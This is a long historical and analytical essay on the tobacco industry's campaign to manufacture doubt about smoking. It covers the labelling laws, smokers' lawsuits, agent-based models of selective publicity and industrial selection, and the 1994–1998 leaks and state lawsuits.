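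In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, described the same approach as a strategy nearly twenty years old. He wrote that it consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending the right to smoke, and calling for objective research as the only way to settle the matter. Panzer thought the strategy had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public, and that they needed a believable alternative to smoking as the cause of lung cancer. He suggested two. One was that smokers differ from non-smokers by constitution. This was essentially Fisher's hypothesis, and Cornfield and his colleagues had published their answer to it in 1959. The other was that so many factors contribute to the diseases linked to smoking that nobody could single out cigarettes.

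### Journalists and doctors

Reporters usually gave both sides of a controversy, and the research committee made sure someone was always available to speak for the other side. In 1954 U.S. News & World Report ran a cover story on Hammond and Horn's early results. *Covering Cancer?*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, records that the magazine also printed a comment by Little, whose committee had done no comparable research. Other industry figures attacked the doctors' motives. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes the head of R. J. Reynolds as saying in 1953 that a startling health claim was one of the best ways for a doctor to get publicity.

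The industry also had its own magazine, *Tobacco and Health Research*. ColdType's *Issue 139* (2017) quotes a Hill and Knowlton executive who advised the magazine in 1968 that the most important stories were those that cast doubt on cause and effect, and that headlines should call out "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!"

In January 1968 the men's magazine *True* published Stanley Frank's article "To Smoke or Not to Smoke—That Is Still the Question", which attacked the Surgeon General's 1964 report and played down the dangers of smoking. Consumers Union estimated in *The truth about True's Article on Smoking* (1968) that more than four million copies were in circulation, including the magazine's own print run of over two million. Consumers Union's subscribers had begun sending it reprints they had received with a note addressed to leaders in their profession. The Tobacco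 Institute had paid for the mailing, but recipients had no way of knowing this.

The companies targeted doctors in particular. In 1954 the research committee sent about 177,000 of them a booklet of sceptical quotations. When the American Cancer Society surveyed American doctors in 1960, only about a third agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. It is hard to say how much of this doubt the industry caused. About 43% of the doctors smoked regularly, which gave them their own reason to doubt the evidence. Many had also trained through laboratory work and individual patients, and were unused to relying on statistics. The campaign probably reinforced doubts that many doctors already had.

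The American Medical Association was slower than its members to take a position. In early 1964 it accepted $10 million from the cigarette companies for research on smoking. Within weeks it told the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, that warning labels were unnecessary because the public already knew the hazards.

### The labelling acts of 1965 and 1969

The commission had proposed a rule requiring warnings on packs and in advertisements within days of the Surgeon General's report. Several states were also considering warnings, so the companies might face different rules in different states. They opposed the commission's rule but came to see that a mild federal label could protect them from stricter requirements. Congress passed a law requiring such a label in 1965, before the commission's rule took effect, and revised it in an act of 1969.

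| | Warning | Where it appeared | Effect on other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade commission's rule, 1964 | Smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases" | Packs and advertisements | Never took effect |
| 1965 act | "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" | Packs only | Blocked any other warning on packs and, until mid-1969, any warning in advertisements |
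| 1969 act | "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health" | Packs only | Barred states from regulating cigarette advertising or promotion on health grounds |

Congress dropped both cancer and death from the wording and left advertisements alone. The 1969 act banned cigarette commercials on television and radio, but it also blocked stronger state measures. California's senate had voted that year to ban all cigarette advertising, which the federal act prevented any state from doing on health grounds. The preemption clauses in these acts later became one of the companies' best defences against smokers who sued them.

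### Why smokers' lawsuits failed

Smokers and their families began suing the cigarette companies in 1954 and brought more than 800 claims over the next forty years. Only two ended in a verdict against a company, and appeals courts reversed both.

One reason was the cost of suing. Lawyers for injured people in the United States usually work for a share of the winnings, so they pay the expenses of a case themselves and lose that money if the case fails. The cigarette companies refused to settle, contested every request for documents, questioned witnesses at length and appealed whenever they could. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds, said in 1988 that the company had won its cases "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money. These tactics also discouraged other lawyers from taking such cases.

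The companies also argued that nobody had proved causation. A plaintiff had to show both that smoking can cause lung cancer and that it had caused this person's illness. Defence experts could point to air pollution, heredity or exposure at work, and the council's research helped provide both the theories and the experts.

The companies also argued that smokers had known the risk and accepted it. In the 1960s, courts often refused compensation to people who knowingly took a risk. An influential 1965 summary of American product law stated that good tobacco was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful.

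Even juries that blamed cigarettes for a smoker's illness or death could find for the manufacturer. In 1960 a Florida jury decided that Lucky Strikes had killed Edwin Green, but that American Tobacco could not have foreseen the danger. In 1962 a Pennsylvania jury decided that smoking was a cause of Otto Pritchard's lung cancer, but that he had knowingly assumed the risk.

*Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (Medical Xpress, 2007) quotes the historian Robert Proctor summing up the combined defence as "everyone knew but no one had proof". The two halves are compatible because they address different legal questions. The plaintiff has to prove causation, which depends on what scientists can demonstrate. Whether a smoker accepted the risk depends on what an ordinary smoker had heard, and years of alarming headlines could be enough. A company could therefore call a scientist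 to say that the question was still open and a historian to say that the public had heard the warnings for decades. The 1965 label suited both arguments because it warned smokers but, by using the word "may", didn't commit the companies to the claim that smoking caused disease.

The weak point in the argument that smokers had accepted the risk was that the companies had spent those decades telling them not to believe the warnings. The companies also had evidence that many smokers did not. In a 1970 study for R. J. Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they did not know. A smoker who had heard that cigarettes were dangerous, but had also heard from the manufacturers that this was unproven, had not clearly accepted the risk. But to argue this in court, a plaintiff had to show what the companies had known.

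### The Cipollone case

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey was the plaintiff who came closest. She began smoking Chesterfields, a Liggett brand, as a teenager in the early 1940s and later switched to filtered brands that she thought were safer. She developed lung cancer in 1981, sued Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard in 1983, and died in 1984. Her husband, Antonio, continued the case.

Rose Cipollone's lawsuit against Liggett and other cigarette companies came before Judge Sarokin, and her lawyers used discovery to obtain many internal documents. But in 1986 an appeals court held that federal labelling law preempted claims about the companies' warnings and advertising after 1965. The jury therefore concentrated on what Liggett had said and failed to say before 1966.

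In June 1988 the jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966. But it also found Rose Cipollone 80% responsible for her own illness, so New Jersey law barred any damages for the missing warning. The jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, but it awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had in effect promised in its advertisements that its cigarettes were safe. The award was the first by an American jury against a cigarette company over a smoker's death, but an appeals court overturned it in 1990 and ordered a new trial.

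In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled on whether federal law preempted smokers' claims against cigarette companies. The leading opinion held that the 1965 act did not bar claims for damages. The 1969 act barred claims that a company's advertising should have carried stronger warnings after the act took effect. Smokers could still sue over broken promises, deliberate fraud or a conspiracy to mislead, the claims for which internal documents mattered most. By then the Cipollones' lawyers had put several million dollars' worth of time and expenses into the case, and the family dropped it a few months later.

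### The companies' defence

The companies never accepted this account of their conduct. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), filed in the federal fraud case, gives their fullest answer. They argued that their promises in the Frank Statement were not false when made, and that they had kept them by funding the council for decades. They denied intending to defraud smokers and said the government had not shown that their statements influenced anyone's decision to buy cigarettes. They also denied that the Plaza meeting had created a joint scheme, although the judge, Gladys Kessler, dated the conspiracy to that meeting (CNNMoney, 2006). The U.S. Department of Justice rejected the companies' claim that their public statements were good-faith opinions, calling it factually false for both disease and addiction.

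The claim about 1954 is the most plausible, given how unsettled the evidence was and what executives seem to have expected. The claim about influence is harder to accept, because John Hill's firm had described the task in 1953 as restoring smokers' confidence, and the companies would have had little reason to spend so much on reassurance if they thought it didn't affect sales.

The council paid well-qualified scientists for genuine research. But when researchers surveyed its grantees in 1989, only about one in six said their project had anything to do with understanding the relationship between smoking and health. The great majority of them believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal disease, a conclusion the council never accepted.

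## How selected but honest research can mislead

The Council for Tobacco Research paid scientists whose honest work could have helped the cigarette companies, though it is not obvious how. Philosophers of science have since built computer models to find out how accurate studies can leave people with false beliefs.

They use agent-based models, in which a programmer creates simulated people, or agents, gives them rules for reasoning and deciding, and lets them interact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, social scientists developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation, and others later applied it to scientific communities.

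*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model to examine whether the tobacco campaign could itself have delayed public acceptance that smoking was dangerous. The historical record can't easily settle this, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies gave money to politicians, so acceptance might have been slow anyway. In a model, a researcher can run the same events with and without the campaign.

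### How the simulated scientists learn

The scientists in the model choose between two actions, A and B, which could be two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B is newer, and the scientists don't know whether it succeeds slightly more or less often than A, though it is in fact better. In the tobacco case, "B is better" stands for "smoking is harmful", and each success of B is an observation supporting that claim.

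Each scientist starts with a random credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The others keep using A and so produce no evidence about B. All of them then revise their credences using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better, or when all of them prefer A. They can wrongly settle on A if early trials of B go badly by chance.

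The scientists revise their credences by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in odds. The odds that B is better are the credence that it is better divided by the credence that it is worse, and the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(result if B is better) / P(result if B is worse)

Suppose B's success rate is 0.6 if it is better and 0.4 if it is worse. A success is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if B is better, so each success multiplies the odds by 1.5. Each failure divides them by 1.5. After s successes and f failures,

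new odds = old odds × 1.5^(s − f)

The model also includes policymakers, who follow the same rule but run no trials. Each listens to some or all of the scientists and begins as a sceptic, with a credence between 0 and 0.5.

### The propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues then add a propagandist, who sees every study and can reach every policymaker. The propagandist passes on only the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded, without inventing or altering any results.

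Suppose ten scientists run ten trials each and get 60 successes in all. There are 20 more successes than failures, so a policymaker who hears about all ten studies multiplies her odds that B is better by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If she began with a credence of 25%, she ends up more than 99.9% sure. Suppose instead that she hears about only two of the studies, which had 4 successes each. She learns of 8 successes and 12 failures, so her odds fall to about a fifth of their starting value, and her credence drops from 25% to about 6%. Both studies were accurate, and she reasoned correctly from the evidence she had.

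In the full model, policymakers also hear from some scientists directly, and Weatherall and colleagues compare the result to a tug of war. With the same numbers, an average study has 6 successes and 4 failures. If a factor of 1.5 in the odds counts as one step, each scientist a policymaker listens to moves her an average of two steps towards the truth per round. About 17% of ten-trial studies have more failures than successes, by an average of 2.8. If all ten scientists are trying B, the propagandist has about 1.7 such studies to pass on each round, which together pull the policymaker back 4.7 steps. If she listens to two scientists, she gains four steps and loses 4.7 each round, so she gradually becomes convinced of something false. If she listens to three, she gains six and eventually learns the truth.

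The simulations followed the same pattern. In one set, 20 scientists ran ten trials each on an action with a true success rate of 0.55. Without a propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. When a propagandist was added, the policymakers typically ended up favouring the wrong action, even though the scientists had all settled on the right one. Policymakers who consulted more of the scientists were misled less.

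Enlarging the scientific community does not generally help a policymaker who still listens to the same few scientists, because the extra studies also give the propagandist more results that point the wrong way to pass on. If the propagandist is influencing policymakers more than the scientists are, prolonging the debate moves policymakers further from the truth. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had shown that slow communication can benefit scientists by keeping them from agreeing too soon on a wrong answer, but the delay may also give a propagandist more time to mislead everyone else.

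### Why small studies help the propagandist

The propagandist relies on studies whose results point the wrong way by chance, and these are much more common when studies are small. At a true success rate of 0.6, about 17% of ten-trial studies have more failures than successes, but only about 2% of hundred-trial studies do. If a field divides 1,000 trials into a hundred ten-trial studies, about 17 will point the wrong way, whereas usually none will if it divides them into ten hundred-trial studies.

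A large effect also gives the propagandist fewer contrary studies to publicise, because fewer studies miss it. The model still fits smoking, because small studies could miss even a very large danger. Smokers died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, but the disease kills few people in any one year. At the death rate Hammond and Horn found among cigarette smokers, a study that followed 1,000 smokers for a year would have had about a 28% chance of recording no lung cancer deaths. By 1964, however, all seven of the large prospective studies had found the association between smoking and lung cancer. The companies had few contrary results of that quality to publicise, which may be partly why they put so much effort into promoting other causes of the disease.

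A company can also run its own studies honestly and publish only the convenient ones. Weatherall and colleagues call this "biased production" and found that a company does best by dividing its trials into the smallest studies others will accept. Suppose it runs 1,000 trials of B, which has a true success rate of 0.6. A single large study would almost certainly favour B, and the company would have nothing to publish. If it treated every trial as a separate study, it could publish about 400 failures and hide about 600 successes. Real studies are never that small, but in the simulations, policymakers' beliefs also became less accurate as the company's studies got smaller.

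Weatherall and colleagues think that a company often does better to publicise other people's results than to produce its own research, particularly when many scientists are working on a hard problem. Publicising costs less, and readers can't dismiss the results as company-funded.

### Balanced reporting

A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose book *Merchants of Doubt* inspired the model, argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to demand coverage of research that favoured it.

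Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policymakers' only source. In each round the journalist reported one study that favoured B and one that favoured A. The policymakers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but more slowly than if the journalist had reported every study, and often more slowly than if the journalist had picked two at random.

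Balanced reporting slows learning, as the ten-trial studies show. At a true success rate of 0.6, studies that favour B average almost 7 successes and those that favour A average 3.6. A balanced pair, with one study of each kind, therefore averages about one more success than failure, while two studies picked at random average about four more. The policymaker still learns because even balanced pairs slightly favour the truth on average, but she learns about a quarter as fast. Balanced reporting did not make the policymakers' beliefs more accurate in any of the cases that Weatherall and colleagues tried.

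### Paying scientists who already agree

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a company can also bias a whole field by choosing which scientists to fund, without changing any scientist's mind. They call this process "industrial selection", and their main example comes from medicine.

Around 1980, doctors believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs would prevent heart attacks, but researchers disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and tended to make the drugs look good. The drug companies sought out researchers who used the quicker method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth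 had favoured the quicker method before the companies paid him. He kept his funding, published prolifically and chaired a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. Counting irregular heartbeats gradually became the standard method, even among researchers with no company money.

In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite one estimate that the drugs had already killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

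In their model, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is actually slightly worse than no treatment, but the researchers use different methods, some of which make it look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of one who remains. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy that researcher. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors the drug by more than a certain margin.

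Suppose a field has 20 researchers who each run 75 trials a round, and four of them use a flattering method. Without company money, a newcomer has a 20% chance of learning that method. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the four, they run 700 of the field's 1,900 trials, and the chance rises to 37%. Once eight researchers use the method and receive the money, the chance is 61%. The method spreads as newcomers replace retiring researchers, even though no one has faked a result or changed their mind to please a sponsor.

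In the simulations, even modest funding from the company made the researchers less likely to settle on the better option. It had no such effect when they all started with the same method, because the company had no other method to favor.

A company can select questions as well as methods. The cigarette companies' research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was sound, but it gave the companies another cause of the disease to point to. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a similar pattern in technology, where Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or facilitated research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing misinformation. This research may be useful, but it directs attention to what users do and away from how the companies design their products.

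### A minority that ignores the evidence

Everyone in these models responds to evidence, even if some see a biased sample of it. Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) modelled the climate dispute in *Influence and seepage* and included contrarians, who hardly respond to evidence at all.

The simulated scientists and contrarians all start out 99% sure that the climate is not changing. Each year from 1950 to 2017 they receive the actual global temperature and calculate the recent trend, β, in degrees per year. They then multiply their odds that the climate is changing by

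10^(β − S)

where S is the agent's bias. They update once from the data and five more times from the trends that other agents report to them. Scientists have no bias (S = 0) and usually look at trends over 15 years. Contrarians have a bias of 0.015 and look at only three years.

If the planet warmed by a steady 0.015 degrees a year, the scientists' odds would grow about eightfold in a decade, while the contrarians' odds would never change, because they would subtract 0.015 from 0.015 and get zero.

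When all the agents were unbiased scientists, they were virtually certain of climate change by about 2000. Unbiased agents who looked only at three-year trends also came to accept it, so short trends alone were not enough to prevent acceptance. The only agents who never accepted it were those with a bias.

Lewandowsky and colleagues then mixed the two groups. When contrarians made up 3% of the agents, roughly their share among practising climate scientists, and spoke no more often than anyone else, they had almost no effect on the scientists. Larger or more vocal minorities delayed scientific agreement but never prevented it, because the scientists kept receiving temperature data.

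The simulated public was easier to mislead because it saw no data and heard only scientists' and contrarians' interpretations of the data. It still came to accept climate change when 20% of the agents were contrarians, as long as it heard from them in proportion to their numbers. It remained unconvinced only when it heard from contrarians far more often than that, and most clearly when they supplied half the messages.

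The model's dates are unreliable. The simulated public accepted climate change much more slowly than the real American public, perhaps because the model leaves out politics and people's trust in particular sources. The agents also count the same temperatures repeatedly, since each year's 15-year trend shares most of its data with the next year's. The finding that contrarians affect the public more than they affect scientists is more believable, because it depends mainly on who has access to the data.

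### What the models suggest doing

Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and that universities judge scientists by the quality of their papers, not the number. Scientists could also combine small studies before publishing them, so that a propagandist can't pick out the misleading ones. But when the true effect is tiny, larger studies can point the wrong way more often. If B succeeds 50.1% of the time, about 25% of two-trial studies have more failures than successes, but about 37% of ten-trial studies do, because half of the two-trial studies are ties. A misleading large study is also more persuasive than a misleading small one.

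Publishing everything would stop a company from hiding its own unfavourable studies, but it would not stop a propagandist from selectively publicising other people's results. In that version of the model, every study is already available and the policymakers don't see most of them. Someone also has to put all the evidence together for them, as the Surgeon General's committee did in 1964.

A complete record would also help a policymaker interpret the results that do reach her. Suppose she hears about the same two unfavourable studies, but knows that there were ten and that the propagandist passes on every study with more failures than successes. The other eight must then have had at least 5 successes each. A study has an 83% chance of doing that well if B is better and a 37% chance if it is worse, so the eight together multiply her odds that B is better by about 700. With the two unfavourable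 studies included, her odds rise about 140-fold instead of falling to a fifth. But she can work this out only if she knows how many studies there were, and outsiders often can't know that about a company's unpublished research, including the safety tests that AI developers run on their own systems.

She could instead give less weight to sources she distrusts. But O'Connor and Weatherall found in other work that some reasonable-looking rules for doing this can leave a community permanently divided.

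Independent funding can make industrial selection worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that supported any researcher who ran at least 75 trials a round. A researcher who could run only 60 trials alone might reach 80 with company money and so qualify for public money too, while one who ran 70 without help got nothing. The agency therefore funded a disproportionate number of researchers whose methods favoured the drug. When it ignored company-funded trials, its money made the community much more accurate. Holman and Bruner expect some opposition to this policy because it disregards work that may be perfectly good.

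### The choice of numbers

These models are open to the obvious criticism that their outcomes depend on numbers the modellers choose. In the example with ten scientists, the policymaker ends up believing something false if she listens to two of them and the truth if she listens to three. Earlier work had the same weakness. In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that the benefit Zollman had found from slow communication appears only when the scientific problem is hard. Weatherall and colleagues set aside one of their own results, about a journalist who reported only surprising studies, because it depended too much on how large the studies were.

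The researchers defend their main results by pointing out that they ran the model with 4 to 50 scientists, 1 to 1,000 trials per study, and success rates from 0.51 to 0.7. Whether the scientists or the propagandist won varied, but policymakers consistently did better when they consulted more scientists or when the effect was larger. In the original model, a policymaker could count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist, especially against policymakers who consulted many scientists, but left the overall pattern the same.

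Weatherall and colleagues also think their model, though simple, is realistic enough to show what might well happen, not only what could possibly happen, and historians have documented that the cigarette companies did pursue this strategy. They accept that the model can't prove the strategy caused the delay in public acceptance. Their reply is convincing about which conditions help a propagandist, but it doesn't show how much difference the tobacco campaign made. Estimating that would require knowing how many studies a legislator in 1960 heard about, and from whom.

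The results could also be an artifact of the basic design, since the models of tobacco and of industrial selection both build on Zollman's. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl 2025) used a less simplified design in which scientists exchange arguments. In one version the industry steered them towards experiments that were unlikely to be informative, and in another it released only the misleading results of its own research. Schöppl made highly optimistic assumptions about everything else and still concluded that industry influence was a plausible threat to scientists' collective reasoning.

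## 1994–1998: Leaked documents, state lawsuits and the tobacco settlement

Until 1994, outsiders had seen little of what the cigarette companies' scientists and lawyers had written about smoking, apart from some documents disclosed in the Cipollone case. By the end of 1998, anyone with an internet connection could read millions of pages. The new disclosures began with a leak at one company's law firm, and state lawsuits then forced the companies to release far more.

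### The hearing of April 1994

In early 1994 David Kessler, head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told Congress that cigarette makers might be adjusting nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. Representative Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, then called the heads of the seven largest companies to testify. On 14 April each said under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

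The companies had two legal reasons to deny addiction. First, their best defence in court was that smokers had freely chosen the risk. *The Influence of the Minnesota Tobacco Trial on the Healthcare Community* (Hurt, 1999) quotes a 1980 memo in which a Tobacco Institute employee relayed a warning from the industry's main law firm. The warning was that addiction was "the most potent weapon" a lawyer could have in a lung cancer case, because the companies couldn't call smoking a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Second, the FDA regulates drugs. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) quotes William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist, who asked in 1969 whether the company really wanted to promote cigarette smoke as a drug. He wrote that it was, of course, a drug, "but there are dangerous FDA implications".

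The executives had testified only about what they believed, so to prove perjury, a prosecutor would have had to show that they believed something else. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but never charged them.

### The Brown & Williamson papers

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that represented Brown & Williamson. While sorting the company's documents, he secretly copied about 4,000 pages. He gave them to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer working with the attorney general of Mississippi, and Waxman soon had a set as well. Waxman read some of the papers into the Congressional Record, and in May 1994 *The New York Times* began a series of articles about them.

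The papers included a 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". As Tobacco Tactics notes, the company's chief executive was one of the men who had just told Congress that nicotine was not addictive.

On 12 May a box of the papers arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a medical professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz (1996) recalled in *Stubbing out the truth* that the only return address was "Mr Butts", apparently after a cartoon character who promotes smoking. So many journalists and lawyers wanted to see the papers that Glantz moved them to the university library. *The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner 1996) describes how the library could admit only one reader at a time, so it decided to scan the papers for a CD-ROM and later for the web.

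Brown & Williamson learned in January 1995 that the library had the papers, when a lawyer suing the company in Mississippi told the court that they were already public. The company sent investigators to watch the reading room, demanded the papers back and asked for the names of everyone who had read them. When the library refused, the company sued.

The company claimed that the papers were stolen property, but it still had the originals, and the library had only copies. The company was in effect asking a court to stop the library from publishing them, which American courts seldom do. On 29 June 1995 the California Supreme Court rejected the company's request, and the library began posting the papers within a day. The company had also subpoenaed Congressman Waxman, but federal courts held that the Constitution protected him. A company spokesman complained that the California decision invited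 people to steal documents and launder them through a library. Weiner, who sympathised with the library, admitted that this was hard to argue with.

More than two dozen publishers turned down a book by Glantz and his colleagues about the papers, and several editors said their lawyers expected Brown & Williamson to sue. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) instead sent five articles to eight reviewers rather than the usual three, accepted them, and published them on 19 July 1995. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) covered 22 years of nicotine research at Brown & Williamson and its British parent. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how lawyers had selected the outside scientists the industry paid. In the same issue, the American Medical Association's trustees urged researchers to refuse tobacco money, which the association had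 accepted in 1964.

*AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995), a note in *The Lancet*, pointed out that newspapers had reported most of these findings a year earlier. But a peer-reviewed analysis was harder for the companies to dismiss than a newspaper's selection from an anonymous leak.

### Jeffrey Wigand

Williams could show what Brown & Williamson's employees had written, but he had never worked on cigarettes. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's head of research from 1989 to 1993, recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, but the network held it back in November 1995. According to *Conspiracy Theory Tobacco Litigation* (1997), CBS feared that Brown & Williamson would sue because Wigand had promised to keep the company's affairs confidential.

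Later that month Wigand testified in Mississippi's lawsuit. He said that Thomas Sandefur, the chief executive who had appeared before Congress, had often acknowledged in conversation that nicotine was addictive. He also said that company lawyers had edited the minutes of a scientific meeting. *The Wall Street Journal* published the testimony in January 1996. CBS then broadcast parts of the interview, in which Wigand said that executives regarded cigarettes as "a delivery device for nicotine".

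Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and collected damaging material about his past. His account of private conversations depended on his credibility, but the 1963 memo supported his claim that the company's leaders had long known nicotine was addictive.

### Why the states could sue

Williams's papers and Wigand's testimony would not have been enough to win a smoker's lawsuit if the jury thought the smoker had chosen the risk. The states avoided this problem by suing for their own losses. They paid much of the cost of Medicaid, the public programme that covers poor Americans' medical care, and had to cover treatment for smoking-related diseases whether or not the patients had known the risk. The Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) puts the medical costs of smoking at more than $50 billion in 1993.

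Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, filed the first such case in May 1994. He argued that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves by keeping the profits from cigarettes while taxpayers covered the medical bills. His side often pointed out that the state, unlike a smoker who sued, had never chosen to smoke. Moore also chose a type of court where a judge decides without a jury.

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in August 1994. Their case relied heavily on consumer protection and antitrust law, so it depended mainly on whether the companies had deceived the public and conspired with one another, and much less on the choices of individual smokers.

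Suing for total costs also made causation easier to prove. A single plaintiff had to show that cigarettes had caused one person's cancer, but a state only needed to estimate what share of its patients would not have fallen ill without them. Suppose 30 of every 100 people smoke, and smokers get lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers. A population that would have 100 cases if nobody smoked would then have 370, with 70 among non-smokers and 300 among smokers. Smoking therefore accounts for 270 of the 370 cases, or 73%, and the state can calculate its costs without identifying which patients those are. Real estimates were more complicated because smokers also differ from non-smokers in income, drinking and other habits, and the companies disputed the models. Florida passed a law in 1994 that explicitly allowed the state to use such statistics and barred the companies from arguing that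 smokers had accepted the risk.

The companies replied that the states had no right to sue over injuries to other people, and that the states had profited from cigarette taxes and saved money when smokers died early. It isn't clear that the states would have won on appeal. From 1999, federal appeals courts threw out similar lawsuits by union health funds, ruling that the funds' losses were too indirect. But every state that came close to a verdict settled first, so no appeals court reviewed a judgment in a state's favour.

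### Minnesota's search for documents

Minnesota's lawyers believed they needed further discovery, although many other lawyers thought the leaked papers had made it unnecessary. The leak covered only one group of companies, and earlier lawsuits had brought out few documents from before the 1980s. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), written by three of Minnesota's lawyers, describes how they got the rest. Their account is partisan, but it relies heavily on court orders and numbered documents.

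The companies first offered only what they had already handed over in other cases. When Minnesota asked for more, their lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "smoking and health", "addictive" and "safer cigarettes". The judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, eventually ordered the companies to produce far more than they ever had before:

| Company | Pages produced before Minnesota's lawsuit | Pages produced in Minnesota |
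|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| British American Tobacco group | None | Several million |
| All defendants | Several million | About 35 million |

Important documents could have stayed hidden among so many pages, and Walburn recalls reading thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. So Minnesota also asked for the indexes that the companies' lawyers had compiled to track the documents. R. J. Reynolds had spent $90 million on its index. The companies argued that the indexes would reveal their lawyers' thinking, but Fitzpatrick ordered them to hand over the neutral parts, such as each document's date, author and title. He calculated that without an index, five lawyers working twelve hours a day would need nine years to read nine million pages. The companies lost after a sixteen-month dispute that went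 to the US Supreme Court.

The lawyers copied only 1–2% of the pages for use at trial. Other states suing the companies soon obtained the same pages, so they did not have to repeat the search.

### Liggett's separate settlements

The cigarette companies had always refused to settle, partly because one payment would encourage other people to sue. But in March 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the major companies with about 2% of the market, settled with five states, including Mississippi, and with the lawyers for a large group of smokers. It promised them a share of its future profits.

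In March 1997 Liggett settled with 22 states and admitted that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry had marketed cigarettes to minors. It also agreed to testify against the other companies and to give up its claim of attorney-client privilege over its documents.

Some of those documents concerned meetings where lawyers from all the companies had planned their joint defence. The other companies went to court to stop Liggett from releasing them, arguing that the privilege was shared and Liggett could not give it up alone. Fitzpatrick had to rule on this claim, and he began his review of privileged documents with Liggett's. One of them described how the industry had sorted the Council for Tobacco Research's special projects. A proposal became a council project if the scientific director liked it. Otherwise it became a "lawyers' special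 project", and the companies claimed privilege over the results.

Liggett probably confessed for business reasons, not out of conscience. A long trial could have bankrupted such a small company, and its owner, Bennett LeBow, was trying to take control of R. J. Reynolds's parent company and hoped that shareholders would welcome an end to the lawsuits. But after the confession, the other companies could no longer tell a jury that every manufacturer considered the science unproven. They began talks with the states within weeks. Liggett's settlement may have hastened the talks, although Mississippi's trial was also only months away.

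### The privileged documents and the Minnesota trial

In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that Minnesota had presented enough evidence of fraud to challenge the companies' claims of privilege. Judge Sarokin had reached a similar conclusion in 1992. Fitzpatrick wrote that the companies should not be able to use convenient health research in their advertising and public relations while claiming privilege for research that contradicted it.

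The companies wanted a court official to examine about twenty documents first and decide later what to do about the rest. Fitzpatrick calculated that at five minutes per privileged document, the official would need 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. Fitzpatrick instead had the documents sorted into categories, such as scientific research and advertising, so that the official could rule on whole groups at a time.

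The companies appealed again and lost in the US Supreme Court in April 1998, more than two months into the trial. They had to hand over about 39,000 documents that they had withheld as privileged. Minnesota's lawyers used the first of them in court on 14 April (McCallum, 1998, *First of 39-thousand secret tobacco documents*). One was Alan Rodgman's 1955 review of cancer studies for R. J. Reynolds. It included a finding that heavy smokers had about 50 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers.

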